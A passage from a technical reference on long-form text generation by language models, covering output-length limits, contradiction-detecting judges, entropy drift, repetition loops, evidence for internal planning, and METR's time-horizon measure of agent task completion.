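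An experiment on multiplication provides better support. If noise comes from attending to the wrong tokens, labelling each digit should help. Raju and Netrapalli told Gemini 2.5 Flash to write numbers as polynomials, so that 7869 becomes 7x³ + 8x² + 6x + 9 and each digit is labelled with its place. Flash then did better than the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did with an ordinary prompt. The labels serve much the same purpose as the record IDs in Long-Transduction.

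### Why early models stopped at 2,000 words

In 2024, models that could read more than 100,000 tokens still had trouble writing more than about 2,000 words. LongWriter, a paper published that year, attributed this to a shortage of long texts among the example answers that developers use to fine-tune models. To create longer examples, LongWriter used a model to plan each text and then write it section by section. After training on these examples, models could write more than 10,000 words in one answer. A successor, LongWriter-Zero, used reinforcement learning instead.

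Models that can write thousands of words in one output can still fall far short of the requested length. *On Stable Long-Form Generation* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested mostly older models on a request for a story of 100 sections, about 20,000 words in all, and repeated each request five times. GPT-4o mini wrote 959 words on average and DeepSeek-V3 wrote 1,854. An 8-billion-parameter LongWriter model averaged 6,320 words, with a standard deviation of 2,866, and on a matching programming task it got only about a third of the required sections right. Some models stopped after a few sections with a polite closing remark, and others jumped from an early section straight to the last one.

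He and colleagues then changed how a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, chose its tokens. They blocked the token that ends the answer until the model reached the last section, and made the next section's heading much more likely once the current section was long enough. The average length rose from 445 words to 15,651, and a judge model gave the stories the same quality score as before, 86.7%. The model could evidently already write at this length. But the headings provided much of the structure, and a good average score doesn't mean that section 90 is consistent with section 3.

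By late 2025, the best models had passed the earlier limit on output length. *Lost in Stories* (Li, Guo et al., 2026) asked models for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words. GPT-5 averaged 9,050 words and Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 8,929, while Grok 4 averaged 2,765 and GPT-4o averaged 1,241. LongWriter-Zero exceeded the requested range, averaging 13,393.

Newer models still have imperfect control over length. *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* (Wan and Chen, 2026) asked models for 10,000 words, about 13,000 tokens, in one call and accepted outputs within 20% of that length. GPT-5.6 Luna met the target on 74% of first attempts, and DeepSeek V4 Flash on only 21%.

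### Instructions and contradictions in long texts

A text can be the right length without following the user's instructions. Two benchmarks from 2024 share the name LongGenBench. One requires a model to answer a series of questions in one long response. The other asks for texts of up to about 32,000 tokens and, according to *GEIS* (2026), attaches instructions to particular times or places in the text. For example, a prompt for a year's diary might require a certain event in week 30. The benchmark can then score whether the diary follows each local instruction separately from whether it is complete. Models had difficulty with texts of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens. LongProc, from 2025, requires a model to collect scattered information into a structured output of up to about 8,000 tokens, which makes it more similar to Long-Transduction.

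He and colleagues specified a first letter, a keyword and a theme for selected sections. Most models met these requirements in texts of 5 to 50 sections. In texts of 500 sections, 100 sections had requirements, and no model wrote more than 40 of those correctly. Because the models tended to leave out large parts of these texts, the score doesn't distinguish ignored instructions from missing sections.

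Li and colleagues looked for contradictions in stories, such as a shy character who suddenly addresses the whole class, or a patient whose name changes. They wrote 2,000 prompts and used another model, o4-mini, to search the resulting stories for 19 types of error. It flagged an average of 0.09 errors per story for GPT-5 and 0.37 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, so at least 91% of GPT-5's stories had no flagged errors. These stories were about 12,000 tokens long, which makes this one of the few direct measurements of consistency at that length. Its accuracy depends on how many errors o4-mini missed.

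The number of reported errors grew roughly in proportion to the length of the story, as it would if the risk per word were constant. But the risk varied within a story. For two Qwen3 models, the passages with errors had 12% and 19% higher entropy than the text as a whole, meaning their predictions were less certain there. This fits the idea of Arbuzov and colleagues that a small share of the tokens accounts for most of the risk.

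Contradictions about geography came on average 31% of the story's length after the fact they contradicted, or about 3,700 tokens in a story of 12,000. Confusions of narrative perspective came on average only 5% of the story's length after the text they conflicted with. A check that compares only neighbouring paragraphs would therefore miss many of the geographical errors.

### How far to trust a model as judge

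To test their judge, Li and colleagues planted 1,000 errors in 200 stories. The judge found 550 of them, and 88% of the errors it reported were real. Two professional web novelists read the same stories in two days and found only 171, so human reading at that pace is not a gold standard for finding errors. If natural errors are as easy to find as planted ones, the true number of errors would be about 1.6 times the number the judge reported.

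The gap between judges can be much larger than that. Wan and Chen used the same error categories with a different judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro. Stories that GPT-5.6 Luna wrote in one call scored 5.4 types of error per 10,000 words, compared with 0.11 for the older GPT-5 when o4-mini was the judge. Wan and Chen used only open-ended prompts, which tend to produce more contradictions, but that is unlikely to explain a 48-fold difference. Scores from one judge can help to rank models, but readers can't treat them as true error counts without knowing how strict the judge is.

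Judges also miss more as the text gets longer. When a model read complete stories of 50,000 or 100,000 words, the number of errors it reported rose much more slowly than the length. For an early version of Wan and Chen's writing system, reported errors per word fell by about 40% between 20,000 and 50,000 words, and by about 40% again between 50,000 and 100,000. Wan and Chen then had the judge read the whole story but report only contradictions that appear in roughly the last 10,000 words. Under this method, the rate for stories that DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote chapter by chapter, with a running summary, rose from 9.2 contradictions per 10,000 words at the shortest length to 11.8 at 100,000 words.

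A falling error density can be misleading in shorter stories too. In *ConWriter* (2026), some models had fewer detected contradictions per word in stories four times as long. This can happen even if the writing is no better, because dividing a few detected errors by more words gives a lower density.

Tests of the judges themselves have only recently reached these lengths. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) uses outputs that average more than 9,000 tokens, whereas outputs in earlier tests typically had fewer than 500. *Long-form RewardBench* (2026) tests reward models, which score a model's answers during reinforcement learning. The reward models did markedly worse on long answers than their overall results suggested, and their performance varied with the length of the answer and the position of the error. Training a model with these scores may therefore reward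 long answers whose mistakes are where the reward model tends to miss them.

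## How generated text drifts away from human text

A judge that misses more errors in longer texts is poorly suited to measuring how quality changes with length. Researchers can instead compare the statistics of generated text with those of human text, which doesn't require a judge. The main test of this kind uses entropy and log loss, two quantities from the start of this reference.

### The entropy test

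As a model reads a human-written document, its log loss per token stays level or falls slightly, and the entropy of its predictions stays steady. *The Stable Entropy Hypothesis and Entropy-Aware Decoding* (Arora, O'Donnell and colleagues, 2023) found that the average entropy of several older models stayed nearly flat while they read news, fiction or Wikipedia.

Suppose a model has read "the train left at" and gives "noon" a probability of 50%, and "six" and "dawn" 25% each. Its entropy is the average of −ln p, weighted by its own probabilities:

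0.5 × 0.69 + 0.25 × 1.39 + 0.25 × 1.39 = 1.04 nats

Log loss averages the same values of −ln p over the words that people write. It is also 1.04 nats if people write "noon" half the time, but rises to 1.25 nats if they write it only 20% of the time, in which case the model is overconfident.

Researchers test whole texts by having a model generate them, recording its entropy at each token, and comparing this with its log loss at the same position in human documents. The model is entropy calibrated if the two match on average. Because the model conditions on its own text as it generates, exposure bias can cause a gap that widens with length, even if the model is well calibrated after every human-written opening.

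*Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (Braverman, Chen and colleagues, 2019) measured this drift using perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the log loss, and the same transformation of entropy. Both express the model's uncertainty as a number of equally likely words. For GPT-2, this number was 23.7 on human text and 61.2 at the 700th word of its own text, a rise equivalent to about 0.95 nats. For another transformer, it rose much less, from 28.1 to 34.7.

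Braverman and colleagues also proved a limit on the drift. Let ε be a model's average extra log loss per token compared with a perfect model. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, summarise the largest possible gap between entropy and log loss at token t as

ε + √(εt)

With ε = 0.01 nats and t = 10,000, the limit on the gap is about 10 nats. Choosing uniformly at random from 100,278 tokens gives an entropy of only 11.5 nats, so the limit guarantees almost nothing. The original theorem covers the average gap over a whole text and includes a factor for vocabulary size, which raises the limit to about 163 nats. Even with the shorter formula, keeping the gap below 0.1 nats at token 10,000 requires an ε of about a millionth of a nat.

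Drift can be very large in principle. Braverman and colleagues describe a model that produces human-like text but has a 1 in T chance, at each token, of switching permanently to random tokens. If T is 10,000, this adds only about 0.0001 nats per token to the model's log loss on human text, but 63% of its texts have turned into noise by token 10,000. If entropy was 2 nats per token before the switch, the average across all texts at that point is about 8. The short formula would allow a gap of only 1 nat here, because it leaves out the vocabulary factor.

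### Drift in larger models

GPT-2 is a small model by current standards, so Cao and colleagues repeated the test on 19 base models, which are trained to predict text but not further trained as assistants. The models came from the Qwen2.5, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Pythia families and had from 0.4 billion to 72 billion parameters. Each model continued 15,000 human-written openings, 5,000 each from Wikipedia articles, short stories, and solutions to programming problems. The continuations were at most 1,024 tokens long.

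Entropy rose above log loss and kept rising as the texts got longer. Large models drifted about as fast as small ones on prose, but noticeably more slowly on code. Cao and colleagues fitted a curve in which the gap between entropy and log loss is proportional to model size raised to an exponent, so a more negative exponent means the gap shrinks faster as models get larger.

| Source of text | Steepness of token frequencies (α) | Predicted exponent | Measured, older families | Measured, newer families |
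|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.92 | +0.09 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
| Stories | 1.11 | −0.10 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
| Code | 1.5 | −0.33 | about −0.2 | about −0.35 |

A model ten times larger has a gap 26% smaller for prose (an exponent of −0.13) and 55% smaller for code (−0.35). Cutting the gap to a tenth would take a model about 50 million times larger for prose and about 720 times larger for code.

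### How a rare token can derail a text

The predicted exponents come from a simplified model of how generation goes wrong. Human language has a long tail of rare words and ideas, and a language model has to give each of them some probability. If it generates one that barely appeared in its training data, its context becomes unfamiliar and its later predictions get worse.

In the simple version, a model counts the tokens in its training data and then writes by sampling from what it has seen. If it ever writes a token that it saw exactly once in training, it derails, and its entropy is C nats higher for the rest of the text. If q is the chance of this happening at each token, the average entropy has risen by token t by

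C × (1 − (1 − q)^t)

This is LeCun's formula again, with derailment as the fatal error and no recovery. While qt is small, the rise is approximately qtC, so it is linear in t.

More training data lowers q, at a rate that depends on the shape of the tail of the token distribution. In a small sample of English, "okapi" might appear once. In a sample ten times larger, it might appear ten times and no longer pose a risk, but many rarer words will now appear just once. If the frequency of the i-th most common token is proportional to 1/i^α, then q is proportional to m^(1/α − 1) for a large training set of m tokens. Ten times more data then cuts q by 54% if α = 1.5, but by only about 20% if α = 1.11.

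The match between predicted and measured exponents is encouraging, but it rests on three sources of text, and Cao and colleagues say that more are needed. The formula also assumes an unlimited vocabulary, which only makes sense when α is above 1, so its prediction for Wikipedia is doubtful. Because a real model has seen nearly every token in its vocabulary many times, Cao and colleagues suggest that the same reasoning applies instead to rare concepts, though nobody has counted these.

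An experiment with smaller models supports part of this account. LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, used one trained network as an artificial language, so they knew the exact probability of every sentence. They trained new models on a million of its sentences. The new models gave well-formed sentences too little probability, especially rare ones, and gave garbled sentences too much. More training data reduced the underestimation but didn't eliminate it. Models of this kind will therefore generate garbled sentences more often than they should, though the experiment didn't test how those sentences affect the text that follows.

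Cao and colleagues studied samples only a tenth as long as the texts at issue here, and drift may not grow in proportion to length. Suppose average entropy has risen by 0.3 nats at token 1,000. If derailing adds 3 nats, then 10% of texts have derailed so far, and the average rise at token 10,000 will be about 2 nats if the rest keep derailing at the same rate. If derailing adds only 0.4 nats, then 75% have already derailed, and the average rise can never exceed 0.4 nats. The forecast would change again if derailed texts could recover. Li and colleagues measured entropy in much longer stories, but we can't use their measurements to choose between these forecasts because they included no comparison with human writing.

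### Steadier text and its cost

Most people who sample from a base model lower the temperature, which shifts probability towards the most likely tokens, or cut off the unlikely ones altogether. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least p. These methods remove most of the rare tokens that might derail a text.

Sampling methods that restrict each token to an allowed set also rule out much of what people write. If a person's choice has an independent 0.1% chance of falling outside that set at each position, the model could produce about one in 22,000 human documents of 10,000 tokens. Log loss reflects this exclusion because it rises when a model gives less probability to real text. The lost variety may not matter to someone who wants one good report, but it does matter when a system compares many attempts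 at a hard problem or writes training data for other models.

In experiments by Cao and colleagues, lower temperatures reduced entropy and raised log loss, as did instruction tuning, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant. Tuning had a stronger effect in the larger Qwen2.5 models, and the largest tuned models ended up with entropy below their log loss. In Llama 3, tuning had the opposite effect on calibration, possibly because the tokenizer was set up incorrectly. *Entropy in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise estimated that text from two groups of models had less entropy per word than a corpus of American English, though its estimates are rough. The trade-off between entropy and log loss helps explain how assistants can write thousands of coherent words even though the base models they are built on drift.

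The trade-off may be avoidable. Cao and colleagues proved that one can calibrate a model without raising its log loss by adjusting each candidate token's probability according to how uncertain the rest of the text would become if the model chose that token. Their procedure needs a separate predictor of future entropy for each combination of position and vocabulary token, or about a billion predictors for a 10,000-token text. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (Ahmed and Singh, 2026) describes a practical approximation called EPIC, which looks only four tokens ahead, a short horizon for controlling a 10,000-token text. EPIC kept entropy much closer to its target than top-k or top-p sampling did. A judge model preferred its stories 58% of the time to those from a competing method that also drops unlikely tokens.

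### Repetition

Text can also drift towards too little entropy. When GPT-2 always took its most probable token, it continued a passage about the American Civil War with "The blockade was broken on 23 December by the British and the Americans", then repeated that sentence again and again. Arora and colleagues (2023) compared ways of choosing tokens from a larger version of GPT-2, using outputs only 128 tokens long. Methods that more often pushed entropy below the normal range for human text also produced more repetition, with a correlation of 0.96.

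Repetition became less common as models and training data improved, but it returned in models that write long reasoning. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested several open reasoning models on AIME competition problems. It counted a response as looping if the same run of 30 consecutive units of text appeared at least 20 times. At low temperature, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from the Qwen family looped in 76% of its responses, and a 32-billion-parameter one in 37%. OpenThinker3-1.5B, a small model trained on the reasoning of a larger one, looped in 30%, while the larger model looped in 4%. Models looped more often on difficult problems than on easy ones.

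Pipis and colleagues explain this with a model that has learned some steps better than others. For example, a teacher might make progress 70% of the time and go back to restate the problem 30% of the time. Its student has learned how to go back, but hasn't learned which of five possible steps forward is right, so it gives each of the five a probability of 14% and going back a probability of 30%. If the student always takes the most probable action, it goes back every time.

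The researchers reproduced the effect by training a small transformer to find its way through simple networks of points. When it always chose the most probable action, it got stuck in loops. Sampling at a temperature of 1 let it escape but didn't correct what it had failed to learn. When its training included some wrong turns, its routes with sampling were still 2.7 times as long as a perfect learner's.

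Loops can reinforce themselves, much as errors do under self-conditioning. When 0.1% of the training examples were endless loops, the trained transformer gave a higher probability to looping back each time it did so. A real model's training data may likewise include a few documents that repeat one passage many times, so when the model repeats itself, it may continue as if the text were another such document.

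Average entropy can look normal even when a model's texts show both kinds of drift. If half of the texts are loops with an entropy near zero and the other half are nonsense at 4 nats, the average is about 2 nats, which looks normal. A useful test would therefore report the spread of entropy across texts as well as the mean.

### What perplexity does not measure

Developers often compare language models by perplexity on human text. This doesn't directly measure how a model performs after its own mistakes, because every prediction starts from text that a person wrote. Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, tried to measure the effect of those mistakes. They had the smallest GPT-2 write up to 512 tokens and compared its predictions along the way with those of a second GPT-2, fine-tuned on Wikipedia, which stood in for a perfect model.

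The total error grew faster than the length of the text. Compared with making each prediction from human text, the total error was 39% higher with ordinary sampling and 61% higher when the model always chose the most probable token. The correlation between log perplexity and average error per token was 0.9997 on human text, but only 0.40 when the model was generating the text.

The near-perfect correlation is expected because, in theory, the two quantities differ only by a constant. The weak correlation is more informative, but it compares different lengths of text from one model, so it doesn't show that perplexity is bad at ranking different models. Using a fine-tuned GPT-2 as the stand-in for a perfect model is also a weakness, since it may itself predict badly after strange text. Sampling at a temperature of 1.2 scored best by this measure, but it produced incoherent text from the larger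 GPT-2 in the 2023 study.

### Drift and correctness

Extreme drift ruins an answer, as when a proof turns into random characters or a model gets stuck in a loop and never reaches its conclusion. But a modest rise in average entropy is hard to interpret. A rise of 0.3 nats could mean that a tenth of the texts have become gibberish, or that all of them are slightly less predictable but still usable, and the first would hurt reliability far more.

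Normal entropy doesn't guarantee that text is true, either. Cao and colleagues print samples from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. One from the middle of the entropy range is a fluent passage about a television show that first aired on August 13 and had a showcase "the following evening on August 19". Another, with an entropy of only 0.07 nats, nearly copies an encyclopaedia entry and is presumably about as accurate as the original. Braverman and colleagues point out that a model ignoring context and drawing words according to their overall frequency would pass the entropy test but write nonsense.

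Low entropy can be a good sign when a task has few correct answers. Ahmed and Singh tested several ways of choosing tokens on some of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. Always choosing the most probable token, the method most prone to repetition in stories, gave 79% correct answers, compared with 74% for top-p sampling and 72% for top-k. EPIC scored 85%, but the reported percentages are consistent with a sample of only 82 problems, in which case it would have answered five more correctly than the method that always chooses the most probable token.

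## Whether models plan ahead of the next token

A text can have normal entropy and no careless slips, and still fail because of an early choice. A proof may start from an assumption too weak to reach the conclusion, or a program may store its data in a form that a later function can't use. Choosing well depends on what has to come later in the text, so it requires some kind of planning.

Bachmann and Nagarajan distinguish failing to carry out a plan from never having learned to make one. Sinha and colleagues supplied the plan in their running-total experiments, so the models could fail only at carrying it out. A program that checks each step and backtracks after an error can help with this kind of failure, because the model usually gets the next step right. It can help much less if the model never learned which step is right, because each retry is just another guess.

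### The star-graph task

To show that ordinary training can leave a model unable to plan, Bachmann and Nagarajan designed a very simple path-finding task. Several arms lead out from a central start node, and the goal is at the end of one of them. The prompt lists the connections in random order and names the start and the goal, and the model has to write out the path between them. Suppose the connections are

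12→40, 40→7, 7→31, 12→5, 5→88, 88→63

and the model has to get from 12 to 63. The answer is 12, 5, 88, 63. It is easy to find by working backwards, because only 88 leads to 63, only 5 leads to 88, and only 12 leads to 5. Working forwards, the choice between 40 and 5 requires following an arm to its end.

Under teacher forcing, the model can predict most of the path without working backwards. When it predicts 88, its input already contains 12 and 5, so it only has to find the connection that begins with 5. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's face. Once the model has learned the shortcut, it learns nothing more about finding paths from the later nodes. It can learn only from the choice between 40 and 5, which requires a chain of backward lookups, and it gets no credit for a partly correct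 chain. If the model had ten possible operations at each of five steps, it would have to find the one combination in 100,000 that works.

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained small transformers, a pretrained GPT-2 and Mamba, a different type of network, on 200,000 graphs of the same shape. The models fitted the training examples perfectly, but on new graphs they did no better than picking an arm at random, with about 50% accuracy for two arms and 10% for ten. When given a random first node, the models followed that node's arm to its end almost every time, whether or not it led to the goal.

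This failure has little to do with length. In a graph with two arms of 10,000 nodes each, a model might follow either arm perfectly but guess which one to enter. Its log loss on the correct path would average only 0.00007 nats per token, yet half of its answers would be wrong from the first choice onwards. If a task had ten such choices in a row, the model would succeed about once in a thousand attempts. A model can therefore have a low average loss even if it predicts the few tokens that determine success no better than chance.

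Writing the path in reverse, from the goal to the start, made the task easy even for models trained from scratch, so the networks could learn a solution and the problem was how they were trained. Bachmann and Nagarajan also tried "teacherless" training, which replaces the answer in the model's input with copies of a dummy token, so the model must predict the whole path from the graph alone. In most cases the models found this too difficult to fit even the training data, but on some of the easier graphs they learned to solve new examples.

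Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that stories pose a similar problem. An author may choose a character's backstory because it will resolve a conflict, even though the conflict comes first in the text. A model trained on the finished story could learn to write a resolution that fits the conflict and backstory before it, without learning to choose ones that lead to a good resolution. They did not test this hypothesis.

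### Training on several future tokens

Another remedy is to train the model to predict several tokens at once. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, gave small transformers extra outputs, each predicting a token further ahead. These outputs are used only in training, and the model still writes one token at a time with its ordinary output. On star graphs with two arms and five-node paths, models trained to predict only the next token stayed at 50% accuracy however many examples they had, while models trained to predict two tokens reached 100% with 500,000 examples.

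Their explanation is easiest to follow for a path of three nodes. At the start node, the ordinary output has to predict the middle node, while the extra output has to predict the goal. The goal is easy to predict because it is in the prompt, so the network's first layer learns to attend to it. The second layer can then learn to find the node that leads to the goal. With next-token training, the first layer has no separate training signal for attending to the goal.

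Training a model to predict several tokens at once can help even when the Clever Hans shortcut is unavailable. Huang and colleagues also used a tree that branches at every node, and in which the earlier nodes on a path never reveal the next one. On this tree, next-token training improved with more data and larger networks, but multi-token training still did better in most settings. The benefit varied widely between tasks. On 3-SAT, where the model must set each variable to true or false so that every condition in a list holds, accuracy rose from 10% with next-token training to 87% with seven-token training. On the arithmetic puzzle Countdown, it rose from 60% to 65%. *Understanding and Enhancing the Planning Capability of Language Models via Multi-Token Prediction* (2025) reports gains of 1.4 to 5.6 percentage points from one form of two-token training on Blocksworld, a planning problem about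 stacking blocks.

There is less evidence that this helps large models plan. Huang and colleagues point out that leading models such as DeepSeek-V3 use multi-token training and that it improves results on mathematics and programming benchmarks, but better planning may not be the cause. Seven tokens is also a very short distance in a text of 10,000.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) suggests that reinforcement learning may also put more pressure on a model to plan, because the model has to continue from its own early choices.

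### Reading future tokens from internal activity

Researchers have also looked for plans inside trained models. At each token and each layer, a transformer computes a long list of numbers called a hidden state. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict something from hidden states, such as a word the model will write later. In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) used a single hidden state to predict later tokens in the output of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. At some layers, the predictions were more than 48% accurate.

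The ability to plan ahead fades quickly with distance. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) trained probes to predict later tokens from the internal activity of large Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models as they continued ordinary text. At eight tokens ahead, the probes did no better than guesses based on how common each token was. Probes for exact tokens could still miss a looser plan, such as the subject of the next paragraph. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) used a broader statistical measure and found that how far ahead models plan depends on the task. When a model had to produce strings that followed a grammar, its activity before the first output token was related mainly to the next few tokens. In path-finding, the relation to later tokens stayed comparatively strong.

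A successful probe doesn't prove that a model is planning. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could easily predict its later tokens, but the model wouldn't need a plan to produce them. Information about later tokens may be a by-product of predicting the next one. For instance, recognising that a text is a recipe helps predict both the next word and words much later.

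Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, changed how models are trained to test whether they plan ahead. Normally, an error on a later token also adjusts the computation at earlier tokens, which can teach a model to prepare information in advance. Wu and colleagues blocked this signal and measured how much worse the models performed. On an artificial task that required preparation, models trained this way failed almost completely. On ordinary text, the log loss of a small GPT-2 rose only from 3.28 to 3.40 nats per token, which suggests that it did little preparation beyond what the present token required. The benefit of preparation grew with size in models of up to 2.8 billion parameters.

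Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, found a much larger effect in tiny models trained on children's stories, where blocking the signal raised the loss from 2.53 to 3.29. But in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, they found that the internal features with the most influence on later predictions were different from those that probes used to read up to five tokens ahead. A model can therefore prepare for later tokens in ways that these probes mostly miss, and much of what the probes read is a by-product.

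### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

The best way to test whether a model uses a plan is to change the plan and see whether the text changes. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, released in October 2024, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They gave the model the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". To trace how it chose the last word, they built an approximate copy of the model out of millions of features, many of which represent a recognisable concept.

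Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model began the second line. When the experimenters suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model tended to end the line with "habit" and changed the words leading up to it. They also inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with the inserted word 70% of the time. In the carrot poem, inserting "green" worked only at the line break.

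These experiments show that Claude 3.5 Haiku can choose a word in advance and write towards it, but not that it always does. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the other poems, their method may have missed the plan, or the model may have improvised.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, used a simpler method on 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They calculated the average difference in hidden states between lines ending in one sound and lines ending in another, then added it to the hidden states at the end of a new first line. This changed the rhyme in the second line and often the words before it. To test whether those words led towards the rhyme, they removed the first line, leaving the model nothing to rhyme with, and had it fill in the last word of the second. The model restored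 the original rhyme more often than chance.

Hanna and Ameisen reached a more cautious conclusion about five Qwen3 models. The models planned over very short distances. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", the 14-billion-parameter version usually wrote "an", to fit "accountant", and suppressing its "accountant" features made "an" less likely. When writing couplets, however, the models planned little at the start of a line. Near the end, they retrieved the rhyming sound from the previous line. Changing the stored sound could change the final rhyme, but the new line led to the new rhyme no better than the original line did.

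The two studies used different tests, which may explain part of the disagreement. Maar and colleagues removed the first line and asked whether the rest of the second line favoured its rhyme at all. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line and asked whether changing the planned sound produced a line that suited it better.

Ma and Rui found that in the largest model of each of their three families, a probe could predict the coming rhyme from the hidden state at the line break. But when they replaced that hidden state with one from a poem that had a different rhyme, only Gemma-3-27B switched rhymes, in up to 63% of cases. The other models took the rhyme from the last word of the first line instead of using the information at the line break.

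*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports similar evidence from programming. In one example, a model was writing a function to form the largest number from a set of digits. Just before it wrote "digits", a feature for "sort" was active, and the model went on to write "digits.sort()". When the researchers suppressed that feature, the model started with "max_num = 0" instead and took a different approach. A plan only a few tokens long can therefore affect the structure of a much longer text.

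### How far ahead the evidence reaches

| Evidence | Distance ahead | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Probes on GPT-J (Pal and colleagues) | Several tokens | Correlational |
| Probes on ordinary text (Ma and Rui) | Fewer than 8 tokens | Correlational |
| Blocking preparation in training (Wu and colleagues, Rofin and colleagues) | At most 64 tokens | Causal, but only for average loss |
| "An" before "accountant" (Hanna and Ameisen) | 2 tokens | Causal |
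| "Sort" in a program (*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*) | A few tokens | Causal |
| Rhymes in Claude 3.5 Haiku (Lindsey and colleagues) | One line, about 8 tokens | Causal |
| Rhymes in 23 open models (Maar and colleagues) | One line | Causal |

The training passages were 64 tokens long, so those experiments could not have detected anything beyond that distance. In these studies, changing a specific plan has changed the text to match at most about one line of verse ahead, which is less than a thousandth of 10,000 tokens.

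The experiments found only short-range planning partly because of their methods. Experimenters need to predict the position and form of a future word. They can do this with a rhyme, but nobody knows in advance which word in the eighth section of a report would show whether the model had planned it. The models tested are also smaller or older than the best ones of late 2026. Models may form longer internal plans, but nobody who needs 10,000 tokens from a model can count on it doing so.

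A long text can stay coherent even if the model doesn't plan far ahead. The model can keep a character's name consistent by looking back at earlier text, as the Qwen3 models did to find a rhyme. But looking back doesn't help with the first choice in a star graph, because the right choice depends on the far end of a path the model hasn't traced yet.

### Internal and written plans

When a model writes an outline first, it can refer to that plan while writing everything that follows. A plan held only in hidden states is harder to preserve, because those states depend only on the text so far, and trimming that text from the context can remove the plan. A person or another program can also read and correct an outline before the model acts on it.

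The star graph gives some direct evidence that writing a plan down helps. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) trained models to write a later point on the path as a subgoal before the path itself, and found that this helped them solve longer problems. The success of reversed paths suggests that a model could also trace the path backwards in its reasoning tokens, since each step is easy in that direction, and then write it forwards as the answer.

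Longer outputs provide less direct evidence of planning. LongWriter obtained much longer texts, as did He and colleagues. These results suggest that an explicit structure helps a model keep writing, but they don't show that the text is well planned. On Sinha and colleagues' running totals, models did better when they reasoned in writing. This suggests that writing down intermediate results helps, but it doesn't show that making a plan does, because the experimenters supplied the plan.

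At 10,000 tokens, the evidence favours written plans. But the plan has to be good, and a model that can't make the crucial choice may write the wrong one into its outline. The model also has to follow the plan, and models failed to do this on the larger Tower of Hanoi puzzles even when the prompt included the algorithm.

A model's written reasoning may not be its real plan either. Maar and colleagues cite a 2023 finding by Turpin and others that models nudged towards a wrong answer often write reasoning that justifies it. The answer then seems to shape the reasoning, over much more text than a line of verse. This could reflect a long internal plan, but the nudge stays in the prompt, so the model may just be rereading it as it writes.

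Researchers could test written plans the way Lindsey and colleagues tested rhymes. They would have a model write an outline for a 10,000-token program or report, change one item near the end of the outline, and check whether both the matching section and the earlier sections that prepare for it changed. Running the same tasks without an outline would show how much the outline improved the result.

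## How agents fail over many steps on realistic tasks

An agent writing a program can run its code, read the error message and try something else, so its error rate per step is a poor guide to whether it will finish the task. Researchers therefore usually record whether the agent completed the whole task, and compare tasks by how long they take a person.

### METR's time horizon

The best-known measure of this kind is METR's time horizon, which is how long a task can take a person before an agent's chance of completing it falls below a stated probability. METR expects an agent with a 50% time horizon of two hours to succeed about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours.

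METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks, which come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, it counts as a two-hour task. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that most tasks have about four human attempts. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable measurements and relied on an expert's estimate. Each agent attempts every task six times, using software tools within limits on tokens and time. A program scores the results, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.

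METR then fits a curve to each agent's successes and failures:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

Here p is the probability of success and t is the time the task takes a human. A more capable agent has a higher α, and β determines how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success, so every doubling of t divides the odds by the same factor. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, as Ord (2025) notes in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* These figures fit odds that halve with every doubling of t: 4 to 1 at 15 minutes, 2 to 1 at half an hour, 1 to 1 at an hour, and 1 to 2 at two hours.

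Because α and β determine the whole curve, the 50% and 80% horizons aren't independent measurements. Thomas Kwa, a main author on the original 2025 paper, pointed out in a note for METR that doing better on hard tasks can lower an agent's estimated 80% horizon.

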